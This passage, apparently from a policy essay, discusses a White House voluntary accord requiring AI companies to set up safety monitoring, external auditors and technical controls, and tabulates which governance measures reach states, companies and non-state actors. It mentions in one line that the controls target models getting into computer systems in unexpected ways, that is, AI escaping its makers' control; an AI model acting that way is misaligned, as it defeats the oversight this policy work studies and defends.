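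By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

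The accord might reduce the pressure on these companies to cut corners, since each can see that its main American competitors have made the same promises. An auditor can also notice a broken promise sooner than an outsider. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They therefore address AI that escapes its makers' control more than the spread of AI to dangerous users.

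Because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave if it decides a competitor is getting ahead. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even binding commitments would not cover Chinese developers.

Secrecy also limits how much American safeguards can reassure anyone else, because a rival can't take comfort from rules it can't read. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the rules for the government's voluntary review of frontier models.

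### Which measures reach non-state actors?

Treaties and crisis channels bind governments. They affect a company only if its government turns the promise into law or an order, and they affect a criminal only if the police can enforce that law. Other measures reach further:

| Measure | States | AI companies | Armed groups and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or incident channel | Yes | Through national law | Hardly at all |
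| Threat of sabotage | Yes | If they have large data centres | Hardly at all |
| AI cartel | Members, and others that need their technology | Members | Only by limiting what they can buy |
| White House accord | No | The six that signed | No |
| Chip guarantees | Yes | Yes | Only if they need many chips |
| Export controls and restricted access | Yes | Yes | Until an open-weight model catches up |
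| Better defences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Measures that depend on promises work best with actors that are few, easy to find and likely to last. These are also the actors that can train frontier models, so an agreement among them could affect which capabilities others eventually get. If the leading developers agreed not to publish models with a particular dangerous capability, small groups would have to wait longer for it. But one important developer that refused could undo much of the benefit.

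Once someone has a dangerous model, governments have to rely on defences and on controlling the other things an attacker needs. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. The check works even on someone who has never signed an agreement, but it fails if the customer can find a supplier that doesn't check.
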